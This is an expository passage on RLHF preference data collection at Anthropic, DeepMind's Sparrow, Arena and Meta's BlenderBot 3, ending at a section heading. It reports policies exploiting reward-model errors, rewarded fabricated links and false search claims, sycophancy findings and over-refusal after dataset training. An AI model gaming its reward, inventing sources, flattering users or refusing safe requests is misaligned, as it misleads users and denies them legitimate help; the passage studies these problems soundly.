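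Anthropic hired raters through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It chose about 30 of them for regular work based on the quality of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, it didn't select raters for their agreement with its researchers, which it measured only afterwards.

### Where the responses came from

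At first, the only model in the interface was a context-distilled one. A pretrained model behaves much more like an assistant if its prompt begins with sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. Context distillation trains the model to behave this way without the prompt. Anthropic placed the sample conversations in front of other text and recorded the pretrained model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. It then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the sample conversations. Anthropic used context distillation instead of the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

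Anthropic trained a reward model on the first comparisons and used it for best-of-n sampling from the context-distilled model. In the last phase, raters talked to models trained with RLHF. Anthropic replaced these models roughly every week for about five weeks and often used several at once.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
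| Best-of-n sampling, most often n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Successive RLHF models | 22,000 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling thus accounts for 44% of the helpfulness comparisons but less than 5% of the red-teaming ones.

Raters could notice the selection because it delayed the response. An ordinary response appeared as the model wrote it, but a best-of-n response couldn't appear until the reward model had scored all the candidates. Raters complained about the wait, and Anthropic raised their pay. When Anthropic compared a best-of-n model with an ordinary one, the interface showed neither response until both were ready, so that speed wouldn't influence the choice.

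### The arithmetic of best-of-16

Suppose the reward model ranks every response that the policy could give to a prompt, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of 16 samples lands below u only if all 16 do, so

P(best of 16 is below u) = u^16.

The best of 16 samples has a 1 in 65,536 chance (0.5^16) of coming from the lower half of the ranking. If every response in the 52,000 helpfulness comparisons had been the best of 16, raters would have seen one or two responses from the lower half among the 104,000. Half of the responses would have come from the top 4.2% of the ranking.

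The slope of this formula, 16u^15, shows how much more or less often a response appears than it would without selection. The very best response appears 16 times as often, while one in the middle of the ranking appears about 2,000 times less often. The KL divergence from the policy is the average of ln(16u^15) over the responses that raters see. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/16, so the divergence is

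ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the general version, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many samples the software draws. The bound is close to the true divergence when any exact wording is very improbable, as it usually is for a chat response of several sentences. Bai and colleagues used the simpler formula ln n, which gives 4.2 nats for the best of 64, whereas the bound is 3.2.

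Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n beats a single sample from the same policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. This counts wins by the reward model's scores, and human raters may disagree with those scores. In Anthropic's tests, raters also favored larger n, preferring the best of 64 to the best of 16 and the best of 16 to the best of four.

Selection removes only the faults that the reward model penalizes. Suppose one sample in ten contains an invented web address. If the reward model scores those samples below all the others, raters will practically never see an invented address. If it scores them above all the others because it favors responses that contain web addresses, raters will see one in 81% of responses (1 − 0.9^16).

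### What Anthropic rated and what it trained

In the best-of-n comparisons, the policy wrote the responses and the reward model chose among them, so raters judged the combined work of two models. Anthropic then trained the policy alone. Reinforcement learning started from the context-distilled model, and the reward model scored every response. The trained policy answered without any selection, whereas DeepMind's finished Sparrow system reranked candidate answers.

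Raters saw complete, unedited samples, and the reward model's input was the conversation followed by the same response. Selecting the best of 16 did, however, narrow the range of quality. A reward model trained only on these responses would have had almost no examples from the lower half of the policy's output, which it would have to score as soon as reinforcement learning began. Anthropic avoided this by also training on the unselected comparisons from the context-distilled model.

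Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses common, and best-of-n data gives the reward model the examples it needs to tell which of them are really good. Anthropic penalized drift from the starting model very lightly, with a coefficient of 0.001 (β in the earlier formula). The KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward and did little to keep the policy as close to its starting point as best-of-16 sampling does. Bai and colleagues estimate very roughly that their final models were at least as helpful as the best of 64 samples from the context-distilled model.

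Anthropic stored the pair of responses that raters compared, with one exception. In the last phase, raters from Upwork could edit one of the two responses. When they did, Anthropic saved the edited version as better than the original and discarded the comparison between the two model responses. This affected less than 10% of the last batch, or at most about 2,200 comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta kept the rejected response in the ranking alongside the edited one.

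### Weak preferences, disagreement and dead links

Anthropic told raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if the two responses were equally good or bad. It then dropped every comparison in which the rater expressed the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

This can exaggerate the difference between responses. Suppose 100 people compare A and B. Forty-five clearly prefer A, 15 clearly prefer B, and 40 see almost no difference, of whom 22 lean toward A and 18 toward B. If all 100 count, A wins 67% of the time, which gives a score difference of ln(67/33), or 0.71. Without the 40, A wins 75% of the time, and the difference grows to ln 3, or 1.10. But *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing people to choose also causes errors, because the reward model misestimates the strength of people's preferences when they see some pairs as ties but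 can't say so.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with raters on only about 63% of comparisons. If one response in each pair is truly better, and researchers and raters make mistakes independently and equally often, then each group is right about 75% of the time, and about 25% of the raters' labels would be wrong, not 37%. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, possibly because it had learned from many raters and their mistakes partly canceled out.

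Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations, but this did little to identify careless raters. Raters who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because choosing between two responses is harder on those subjects.

Raters made some systematic mistakes, such as often preferring responses with web addresses that didn't work. Bai and colleagues call these one of the simplest lies to catch, and say they hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking. However, Anthropic's longer instructions asked raters to check specific claims and to view links "with great suspicion", because the assistant had no internet access and often made links up. Permission to skip checking therefore can't be the whole explanation. Raters on Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, were paid per task, which rewarded them for working fast.

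The raters could see the whole address, so the display did not cause this error, but they needed to click on the address to catch it. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) later examined 50 examples with questions from Anthropic's dataset and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were factually wrong. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be 14 points higher or lower, and in some cases the other answer may have been just as wrong.

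A reward model trained on these choices had trouble with confident falsehoods. In a test that Anthropic's researchers wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and gives a fluent explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the second response. It had been trained on samples from models, not on text that people wrote to mislead it, but its mistake resembles the raters' mistakes.

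### Weekly retraining and its limits

Bai and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

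This test can't detect an error that both reward models share. If raters like dead links, both halves of the data contain that preference, and both models can learn it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that shared failures make the experiment inconclusive.

To correct the drift, they used what they call iterated online training. They trained the best policy they could, collected new comparisons of its responses, trained a new reward model on the old and new data, and then trained another policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they offered raters several versions of the policy at once to keep some variety. The final reward model was less accurate at comparing better responses. It predicted 74% of raters' choices correctly for the context-distilled model's responses, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for the RLHF models' responses.

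To check whether the gains came from more data alone, Anthropic trained two policies on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the context-distilled model, and the other about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. Its data included both best-of-n and RLHF responses, so the experiment can't separate their contributions.

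Even with fresh data, the reward model predicted that the policies would win more often than they did. Much of the gap arose because the text before the responses differed. During training, a policy wrote only the last response in a conversation that earlier models had conducted, but when raters compared two policies, those policies wrote every response. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Bai and colleagues scored the raters' actual conversations instead.

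### Audits of the released data

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons in its HH-RLHF dataset with the paper and the red-teaming comparisons later. By the time Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the red-teaming conversations, each with the response labeled less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. In another 44.5% the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and the remaining 43.7% were harmful. The auditors judged each conversation only once, but the proportions are too lopsided for a few disagreements to matter.

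The way Anthropic collected the data explains much of this. Nearly all the red-teaming responses were unselected samples from the context-distilled model, and raters picked the worse response in each pair. The other response was labeled "harmless" even if it was also harmful or made no sense. That label isn't necessarily an error when training a reward model, which learns only relative scores, because one harmful response can be less bad than another. It becomes a problem when developers treat the preferred responses as examples to imitate.

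To test the dataset's effects, Chehbouni and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. After training on the helpfulness data alone, it refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe prompts. The test counted phrases like "I'm sorry" as refusals, so it would have counted some apologies from a model that was merely confused. Bai and colleagues never fine-tuned their policy on the preferred responses, so their models may not have had these faults to the same degree.

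Automatic methods give different estimates of how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used the program Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of the samples as possibly mislabeled. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the labels and reversed the 25% that the model disagreed with. A language model trained on the changed labels improved more than one trained on the originals, so the reversals probably fixed more labels than they spoiled. Neither figure is a count of human-confirmed mistakes. Many pairs may have no clear winner, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that paired responses in this dataset are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another public dataset.

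In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Anthropic's researchers later examined what the helpfulness raters had rewarded. They described the responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from them. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which response a rater preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses when everything else was equal.

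*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question using a grader that accounts for whether the user is right. Across Anthropic's data and two other datasets, preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so raters who seemed to prefer flattery may sometimes have been choosing the correct answer.

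## DeepMind's Sparrow: raters see a rendered answer with quoted evidence

Anthropic's raters could have caught dead web addresses by clicking on them, but often they didn't. DeepMind made checking easier with Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web. When Sparrow used a search result, raters saw a quotation from it beside the reply. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow was a research system, and according to the paper, its rules of behavior would need a lot more work before real-world use.

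The first raters judged Chinchilla itself, with a prompt of sample conversations instead of fine-tuning. Later raters judged successive versions of Sparrow.

### From transcript to screen

The policy read each conversation as plain text, laid out like the script of a play. Besides the user and Sparrow, the script had parts called Search Query and Search Results. A reply with evidence took four steps:

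1. The policy wrote a search query.
2. Software sent the query to Google and copied the text of a page that came up.
3. Software cut that text down to a fragment of up to 500 characters and added it to the script.
4. The policy wrote a reply based on the conversation and the fragment.

The fragment had to be short because it shared the policy's 2,048-token context with the prompt and the conversation so far. To choose the fragment, the software searched the page for the snippet that Google returns with each result. It kept up to 100 characters before the snippet and filled the remaining space with the text after it. If it couldn't find a good match, it used Google's snippet alone.

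Software showed the script to raters as a chat window, with the fragment displayed as a quotation from the web. The example conversations in Glaese and colleagues' paper include the quotations but not the search queries, so raters probably didn't see the queries.

The rater and the policy therefore had the same evidence, so it is fair to ask the rater whether the reply follows from it. But neither had the rest of the page. When asked for the most performed Shakespeare play, Sparrow named *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and said it had been staged 118 times. That number was in the fragment, but the full page showed that it came from a sample of 1,000 productions. A rater who saw only the fragment would have had good reason to call the reply supported.

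Raters can catch some of these errors with common sense. In another conversation, Sparrow misread a table's swimming rating of 7.88 out of ten as a time in seconds for 100 metres, then said that many people had swum that fast.

### Four replies, and questions before the choice

DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They read an unfinished conversation, picked the best of several continuations, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. In this task the model also wrote the user's messages, and raters picked the best of those in the same way. Anthropic's raters wrote the user's messages themselves.

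About 65% of the comparisons collected for Sparrow offered four replies, two with evidence and two without. The rater's choice could therefore teach the reward model when to search as well as which reply was better. In their evaluations, Glaese and colleagues compared three models at a time because they worried that raters with only two options would always pick the one with evidence, or always the one without, instead of reading carefully.

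Raters answered several questions before they chose. Before they saw any reply, they said whether the AI should search the internet to support its response. They then judged separately whether each reply was plausible, meaning reasonable, on topic and possibly true. If a reply had evidence, they also said whether the evidence supported it, and if it had none, whether facts from the internet could support it.

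These questions made it hard to pick a reply without looking at its evidence. They also produced some inconsistent answers. In a later evaluation, raters wanted evidence in 7% of cases where Sparrow gave none, but about half the time they changed their minds after reading the reply.

In a separate task, DeepMind gave each rater one of 23 rules it had written, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked them to try to make Sparrow break it in conversation. The rater then said whether Sparrow had followed the rule. DeepMind used the resulting 14,576 conversations to train a second reward model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule.

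### What the preference model read

The stored text for a reply with evidence contained the search query, the fragment and the reply. The preference reward model therefore received a query that raters had probably not seen. DeepMind removed the queries and fragments from earlier turns, even though an earlier quotation might have influenced the rater's choice.

DeepMind also made extra training examples by cutting the stored text off after the query or after the fragment, keeping the rater's original choice as the label. This trained the reward model to score a search before the policy had written the reply, which was necessary because reinforcement learning rewarded queries separately. But if a rater chose a reply for its clear wording, the query behind it was also labelled as preferred, even if it was mediocre.

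Each training example also contained a reply from an unrelated conversation, which the software labeled as worse than the rater's choice. No rater had compared the two, although hardly anyone would have preferred the unrelated reply. This was meant to teach the reward model to penalize off-topic replies.

Almost a third of the comparisons came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind model that answered single questions with quotations. Its raters chose between two answers that both had evidence, so their choices could not be used to learn when a model should search.

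### Reranking with eight candidates

The finished system wrote eight replies to each message and displayed only one. The policy wrote four replies without searching. It also wrote two search queries, and software took two results from each, so the policy could write four more replies, each based on a different fragment. The two reward models then scored all eight with this formula:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n).

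P is the reply's preference score, and A is the average preference score on a test set. Each R is the estimated probability that the reply follows a given rule, and n is the number of rules. The first factor equals σ(P − A), the Bradley-Terry probability that raters would prefer this reply to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

When there are many rules, a geometric mean can lower the score only slightly for a single bad violation. Suppose one reply scores 1.2 points above average for preference, so its first factor is 0.77. It is certain to follow 22 of the 23 rules but has only a 10% chance of following the last one. Its second factor is 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90, and its total is 0.70. A second reply that is average for preference and follows every rule scores only 0.50. The first reply would score lower than the second only if its chance of following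 the last rule were below about 1 in 20,000. In practice, a bad reply may break several rules, which would lower its score further.

Reranking also determined whether Sparrow showed evidence, which appeared only if the top-ranked reply included a quotation. This choice matched raters' views more than 90% of the time.

It is unclear whether DeepMind's raters judged reranked replies in training. Glaese and colleagues say that the preference data came from prompted Chinchilla or earlier versions of Sparrow, and their appendix counts the comparisons by number of options, but they don't say whether software had reranked any of the options. Reranked replies are more likely to appear in the training data for the rule-violation model, which included ordinary conversations as well as attacks. DeepMind held 100 ordinary conversations with the reranked system for an evaluation, but Glaese and colleagues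 don't say whether it reused them for training.

### Which results describe the policy

Sparrow's best-known result is that raters found 78% of its replies with evidence both supported and plausible. This figure describes the system with eight candidates. The table gives the same measure for other versions:

| Model | Without eight candidates | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla | 70% | 71% |
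| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% | 78% |

In the middle column, the first two models chose whether to search. For the third, the reward models selected between two candidate responses, one with evidence and one without.

With only two candidates, the model trained by reinforcement learning did no better on this measure than prompted Chinchilla. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, which gave evidence for 87% of the questions that needed it, while prompted Chinchilla did so for only 70% and may have skipped the harder ones. Still, going from two candidates to eight raised the score by ten points without changing the policy.

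An answer rated "supported and plausible" can also be false, as the Shakespeare reply shows. In the evaluation with 100 ordinary conversations, the researchers checked the facts themselves and judged around 80% of the reranked system's answers true or mostly true. Raters called the system trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for prompted Chinchilla without search.

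When participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This second headline result also describes the reranked system. Training and reranking reduced violations of some rules, but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice.

Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. To protect raters, DeepMind had collected less data on these rules. Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical advice or a stereotype, and a supporting quotation makes such a reply look better to the rater. Finally, many of the raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". They could read the whole reply but didn't know what DeepMind wanted it to avoid. The preference model could then learn to reward the violations that the rule model was supposed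 to penalize.

Some experiments tested the policy alone, with evidence and reranking switched off. Training only on preferences made raters like the replies much more, but also made the policy break more rules. Adding the rule model's score and training on hostile questions reduced violations.

### Formatted text and the marks behind it

Sparrow's raters saw a chat window, while its reward models received the dialogue as a text transcript. Nearly all chat training has this difference. Language models write in Markdown, a simple notation in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, a number sign starts a heading and a hyphen starts a list item. The reward model receives these symbols as text, while the rater sees the formatting they produce.

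Rendering alters the answer only mildly, since the words stay the same. If every rater uses the same interface, the reward model can learn how the asterisks affect raters. But if some raters see bold type and others see raw asterisks, identical stored texts get labels based on different displays. A single missing mark in the notation can also turn a table into a jumble on the screen while hardly changing the stored text.

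To make GopherCite's answers comparable in style to answers written by people, DeepMind merged each answer and its quotation into a single text, using a randomly chosen template (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). Raters preferred these merged answers to top-rated Reddit answers with links 42.9% of the time.

Markup makes some biases easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures a reward model's bias toward bold type by counting the double asterisks in a response, and measures three other biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

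Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much such features affect the choice. They took responses that contained a feature, made copies without it, and asked language models and reward models to compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no bias would pick the formatted version about 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win:

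| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general language model, and the others are open models built to judge responses. All five were biased toward bold type, but FsfairX and OffsetBias were biased against emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove other biases. It favored bold less than FsfairX did, but favored lists more.

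People share some of these tastes. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chat models, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Voters also favored bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and had no similar preference for emojis or links. The votes compared responses from different models, so the longer ones may have won because they were better.

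A small amount of data can bias a reward model toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with no bold type or lists, and it scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs in which the bold version always won, making up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the figure rose to 88%. The same share of list examples raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

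The policy can then exaggerate the bias, because adding asterisks is easier than writing a better answer. Zhang and colleagues used four of their reward models to label training data for Llama 3, which already used a lot of bold type and lists. After DPO, all four models used more of both, including the one whose reward model had no examples of either in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues' test can't show how far the models' preferences differ from raters', because no people judged its matched pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes that comparison with a similar method, changing one feature of a response, such as the amount of jargon, while keeping the length roughly equal. It collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each feature, then measured how often a reward model disagreed with the human majority. This shows whether the reward model matches people's preference for a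 feature or exaggerates it.

Replacing raters with a language model also changes the bias. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven language models with Chatbot Arena voters and estimated how each feature contributed to their disagreements. Length and bold type had significant effects in opposite directions for all seven models, while lists and headings had no significant effect for any of them.

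### Adjusting public votes for style

Visitors to sites like Chatbot Arena, now Arena.ai, see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. The sites turn these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model can therefore climb the ranking by writing longer answers with more headings, so Arena.ai introduced "style control" to correct for this. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes another vote-based rating system for models that uses the same method, reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

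Style control adds a term to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·z).

The r values are the two models' ratings. The vector z holds the differences between the answers in length, headings, list items and bold passages, and γ holds a weight for each difference. The software estimates the weights and ratings together from the votes. On *RSI Arena*'s scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of votes when their answers have the same style. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 64% of votes because its formatting is more attractive. It would be rated 100 points higher if the formula had no style term. The style term accounts for the formatting advantage, so the two ratings are equal.

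The adjustment can also remove points a model deserves. A longer answer may contain a useful warning or a second solution, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. The votes alone don't show whether people valued the extra content or just preferred a longer answer.

Researchers also have to decide which features to count as style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, adds emojis, code blocks, readability and variety of vocabulary. The share of unique words usually falls as answers get longer, so the researchers also measured variety within a moving window of 50 words.

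*RSI Arena* leaves answers that use web search out of its ratings, and Arena.ai rates them separately, because search results and citations change the style of an answer. An adjustment for length and bold type wouldn't account for a column of sources beside the text. These corrections apply only to the ratings. The votes still reflect people's taste for formatting, so a reward model trained on them without a similar correction could learn that taste.

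### RedNote's search: raters see the analysis and the sources

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system whose raters see more than Sparrow's did. The system answers searches on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, by combining posts and web pages into a written reply. Raters see the user's query, the candidate replies, the reference notes the system retrieved, and the policy's analysis of what the user wanted. They score each reply on points such as factual accuracy and safety, then compare the replies side by side.

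Extra information can help raters, but a well-argued analysis may also persuade them that a reply is good before they have checked it. Wu and colleagues therefore used two groups of raters. A "blind" group saw only the query and the answer, as a user would. An "assisted" group also saw the citations and the reasoning of the automatic judge that was scoring the reply. If the groups disagreed, senior experts decided. The assisted group could find errors that sounded plausible, and the blind group's scores showed when the extra material might have swayed the assisted group.

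RedNote used these ratings to calibrate language-model judges, which then scored replies during reinforcement learning. The judges scored both the policy's analysis and its answer, using the query, the earlier conversation and the retrieved evidence. Simple rules checked the Markdown and length, so those checks didn't depend on human taste.

Like Sparrow's formula, Wu and colleagues' reward multiplies a measure of usefulness by a geometric mean of scores, here for nine basic requirements. They raise each score slightly to avoid zeros, so a reply that completely fails one requirement and meets the other eight still keeps about 60% of its reward.

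Wu and colleagues' reward system ranked pairs of replies in the same order as experts 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 72% for two other automatic methods. In a live test, the share of searches in which users stayed on the answer for more than five seconds rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. They report no separate test of the two-group procedure, so its contribution to these gains is unknown.

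## BlenderBot 3: the public rates a chatbot behind a safety filter

In the cases so far, raters judged words a model had written, even when software had selected, shortened or formatted them. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta opened to the public in August 2022, could also rate words the model hadn't written. If a safety classifier flagged the model's reply, software replaced it with a stock message. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes rating buttons on every chat message, which would include the stock ones.

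Meta made the 175-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning its own pretrained model, OPT-175B, on crowdsourced data. The chatbot could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Visitors had to be adults in the United States and promise not to provoke it into offensive statements, and they could choose not to share a conversation. Meta collected and released more than 353,000 conversations from those who did share, along with over 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used this data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

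### What the filter checked

Meta's researchers had developed this kind of filter two years earlier, on a smaller BlenderBot. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a classifier checks both the user's message and the model's reply. If it flags either one, the software sends a prepared message. One version is a noncommittal apology that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other proposes a new subject, picked at random from 1,087 safe topics. The prepared message then enters the conversation history, so the model treats it as its own earlier turn.

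*SaFeRDialogues* (2021), a study of how chatbots respond to criticism, gives an example of a safety layer replacing a chatbot's answer with a change of subject. One speaker says that women belong in the kitchen, and the other objects that this is sexist. Without the safety layer, the 2020 chatbot insisted that the remark was not sexist but biological. With the layer on, it suggested talking about backstroke. Someone who gave the backstroke reply a thumbs-down would have been rating the filter's change of subject, not the much worse answer it replaced.

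Xu and colleagues describe a classifier that checks BlenderBot 3's reply and a system that substitutes a stock reply if the classifier finds it unsafe. Meta had trained this classifier on toxic comments from Wikipedia and on messages from crowdworkers, some of whom were trying to fool a classifier or provoke a chatbot. The 2023 paper doesn't say whether an offensive message from the user could also trigger a stock reply, as in the 2020 design, or how the demo worded its stock replies. It also doesn't mention a word list. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* considered blocking listed words while the model writes, but warned that a model can still write something offensive using only safe words.

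The 2023 paper gives no count of stock replies either, but one of its experiments suggests they could have been common in hostile conversations. Without the filter, a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 gave unsafe replies about 2% of the time in safe conversations and 36% of the time in the most hostile ones. A classifier judged these replies, and the researchers had picked difficult moments from the hostile conversations, so the larger model's average was probably lower. Crowdworkers found only 2.4% of the public demo's messages inappropriate in hostile conversations and 0.6% in ordinary ones, but these figures describe the model and filter together.

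### The buttons, and what users could report

Visitors who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason, which Meta AI lists as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or other. They could then write a comment, which the chatbot answered before the conversation continued. The interface could also show the search results or memories behind a message, and it highlighted when the system had detected and avoided an inappropriate response. Attentive visitors could therefore tell that the filter had blocked a response, but not necessarily what the response was.

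None of the reasons let a user report that the filter had blocked a harmless answer. The closest was probably "off-topic". Meta acknowledged in its announcement that avoiding sensitive subjects can produce replies that seem off-topic. An "off-topic" label could therefore mean either that the model had failed to follow the conversation or that the filter had changed the subject by design.

Users could not suggest a better reply through these buttons. Suggested replies came from a separate study with crowdworkers, Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search, which used the earlier BlenderBot 2. That study compared good-or-bad ratings, free comments and suggested replies, according to its page on ParlAI, Meta's platform for dialogue research. Xu and colleagues used the public demo's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reasons users gave, but not its free comments.

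About a third of users gave feedback, but they reacted to only about 4% of the chatbot's messages. To check this feedback, Meta had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view:

| User's reaction | Chatbot messages | Share crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
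| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

The users' feedback was somewhat informative, but crowdworkers approved of more than half of the messages that users had called nonsensical. Some of those users may have clicked carelessly or dishonestly, and others may have wanted something from the conversation that a crowdworker reading it later couldn't see.

### Which text Meta stored with a thumbs-down

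Suppose the model writes an insult, the filter replaces it with an offer to talk about backstroke, and the user clicks thumbs-down. Meta could have stored the click with the insult, the offer, or both, or it could have dropped the turn. Neither the 2023 paper nor the instructions for using the released data specify which it did.

The available evidence suggests that Meta saved the stock offer in the data, not the blocked reply. Xu and colleagues' instructions describe each training example as the conversation so far plus the chatbot message that followed, and in the 2020 design a stock reply becomes part of the conversation. According to the 2023 paper, the safety classifier was running during the demo, so any unsafe chatbot message in the data is one that the classifier missed. That would be false if Meta had saved the blocked replies as ordinary messages.

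If so, the stored text matches what the user saw, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. The difference is that the policy wrote none of the stock reply, while in 2019 it had written all the text that remained after the cut. A thumbs-down on the stock reply's offer to change the subject would teach a reward model to score changes of subject lower, and the blocked insult would get no label.

The released data may not make these turns easy to separate. Its safety flags let researchers leave out conversations with hostile users, but the flags come from a later classifier, not the one in the demo, so they don't show which replies the demo's filter replaced. A separate data card describes further attributes of each message, which may include a mark for stock replies. Researchers could also search for stock replies by their repeated wording.

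### Training without reinforcement learning

Meta did not use BlenderBot 3x's reward model for standard RLHF. Users had rated messages one at a time rather than comparing two, so there were no pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula. Xu and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether people would call a message good or bad, then used it to label the chatbot's messages from the demo, most of which no one had rated.

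The researchers trained the language model to imitate the good messages. For the bad ones they used a method called the Cringe loss. At each token of a bad message, the method samples an alternative from the model's own likely next tokens and trains the model to make that alternative more probable relative to the original token. If the message is "Paris is a fruit", the alternative to "fruit" might be "city". The method does the same at every other token, including "Paris", even though that word wasn't wrong. The researchers then generated new replies from the improved model, labeled them with the reward model and trained again.

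Public ratings were a weak basis for the reward model. A model trained on 94,428 user reactions agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages, compared with 88.8% for one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels. In a related test, fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels were enough to reach 82.5%. But crowdworkers also labeled the test messages, so part of the gap may come from differences in taste between the public and paid workers rather than mistakes by the public.

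Clicks became more useful once a reward model had extended them to unrated messages. In tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, training directly on users' clicks raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 85.1%, while using a reward model trained only on those clicks raised it to 89.5%. The main reward model judged which replies were good, so these shares may overstate the benefit of methods that rely on similar models. Direct training on the clicks did worse than no feedback at all on a second measure, overlap with expert-written replies.

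Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the full-size BlenderBot 3's replies good. That share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds of training. All of these replies came from safe conversations, where a filter would rarely have mattered.

Meta also put the new model on the public website. Over 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%. Both models ran behind the same improved filter. The largest drop was in "off topic" labels, from 0.67% to 0.30%. The new model may have stayed on topic better, but it may also have triggered the filter less often and so sent fewer stock replies. Users called its messages nonsensical slightly more often than the old model's, though these differences come from a small number of clicks.

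### When the model learns the stock reply

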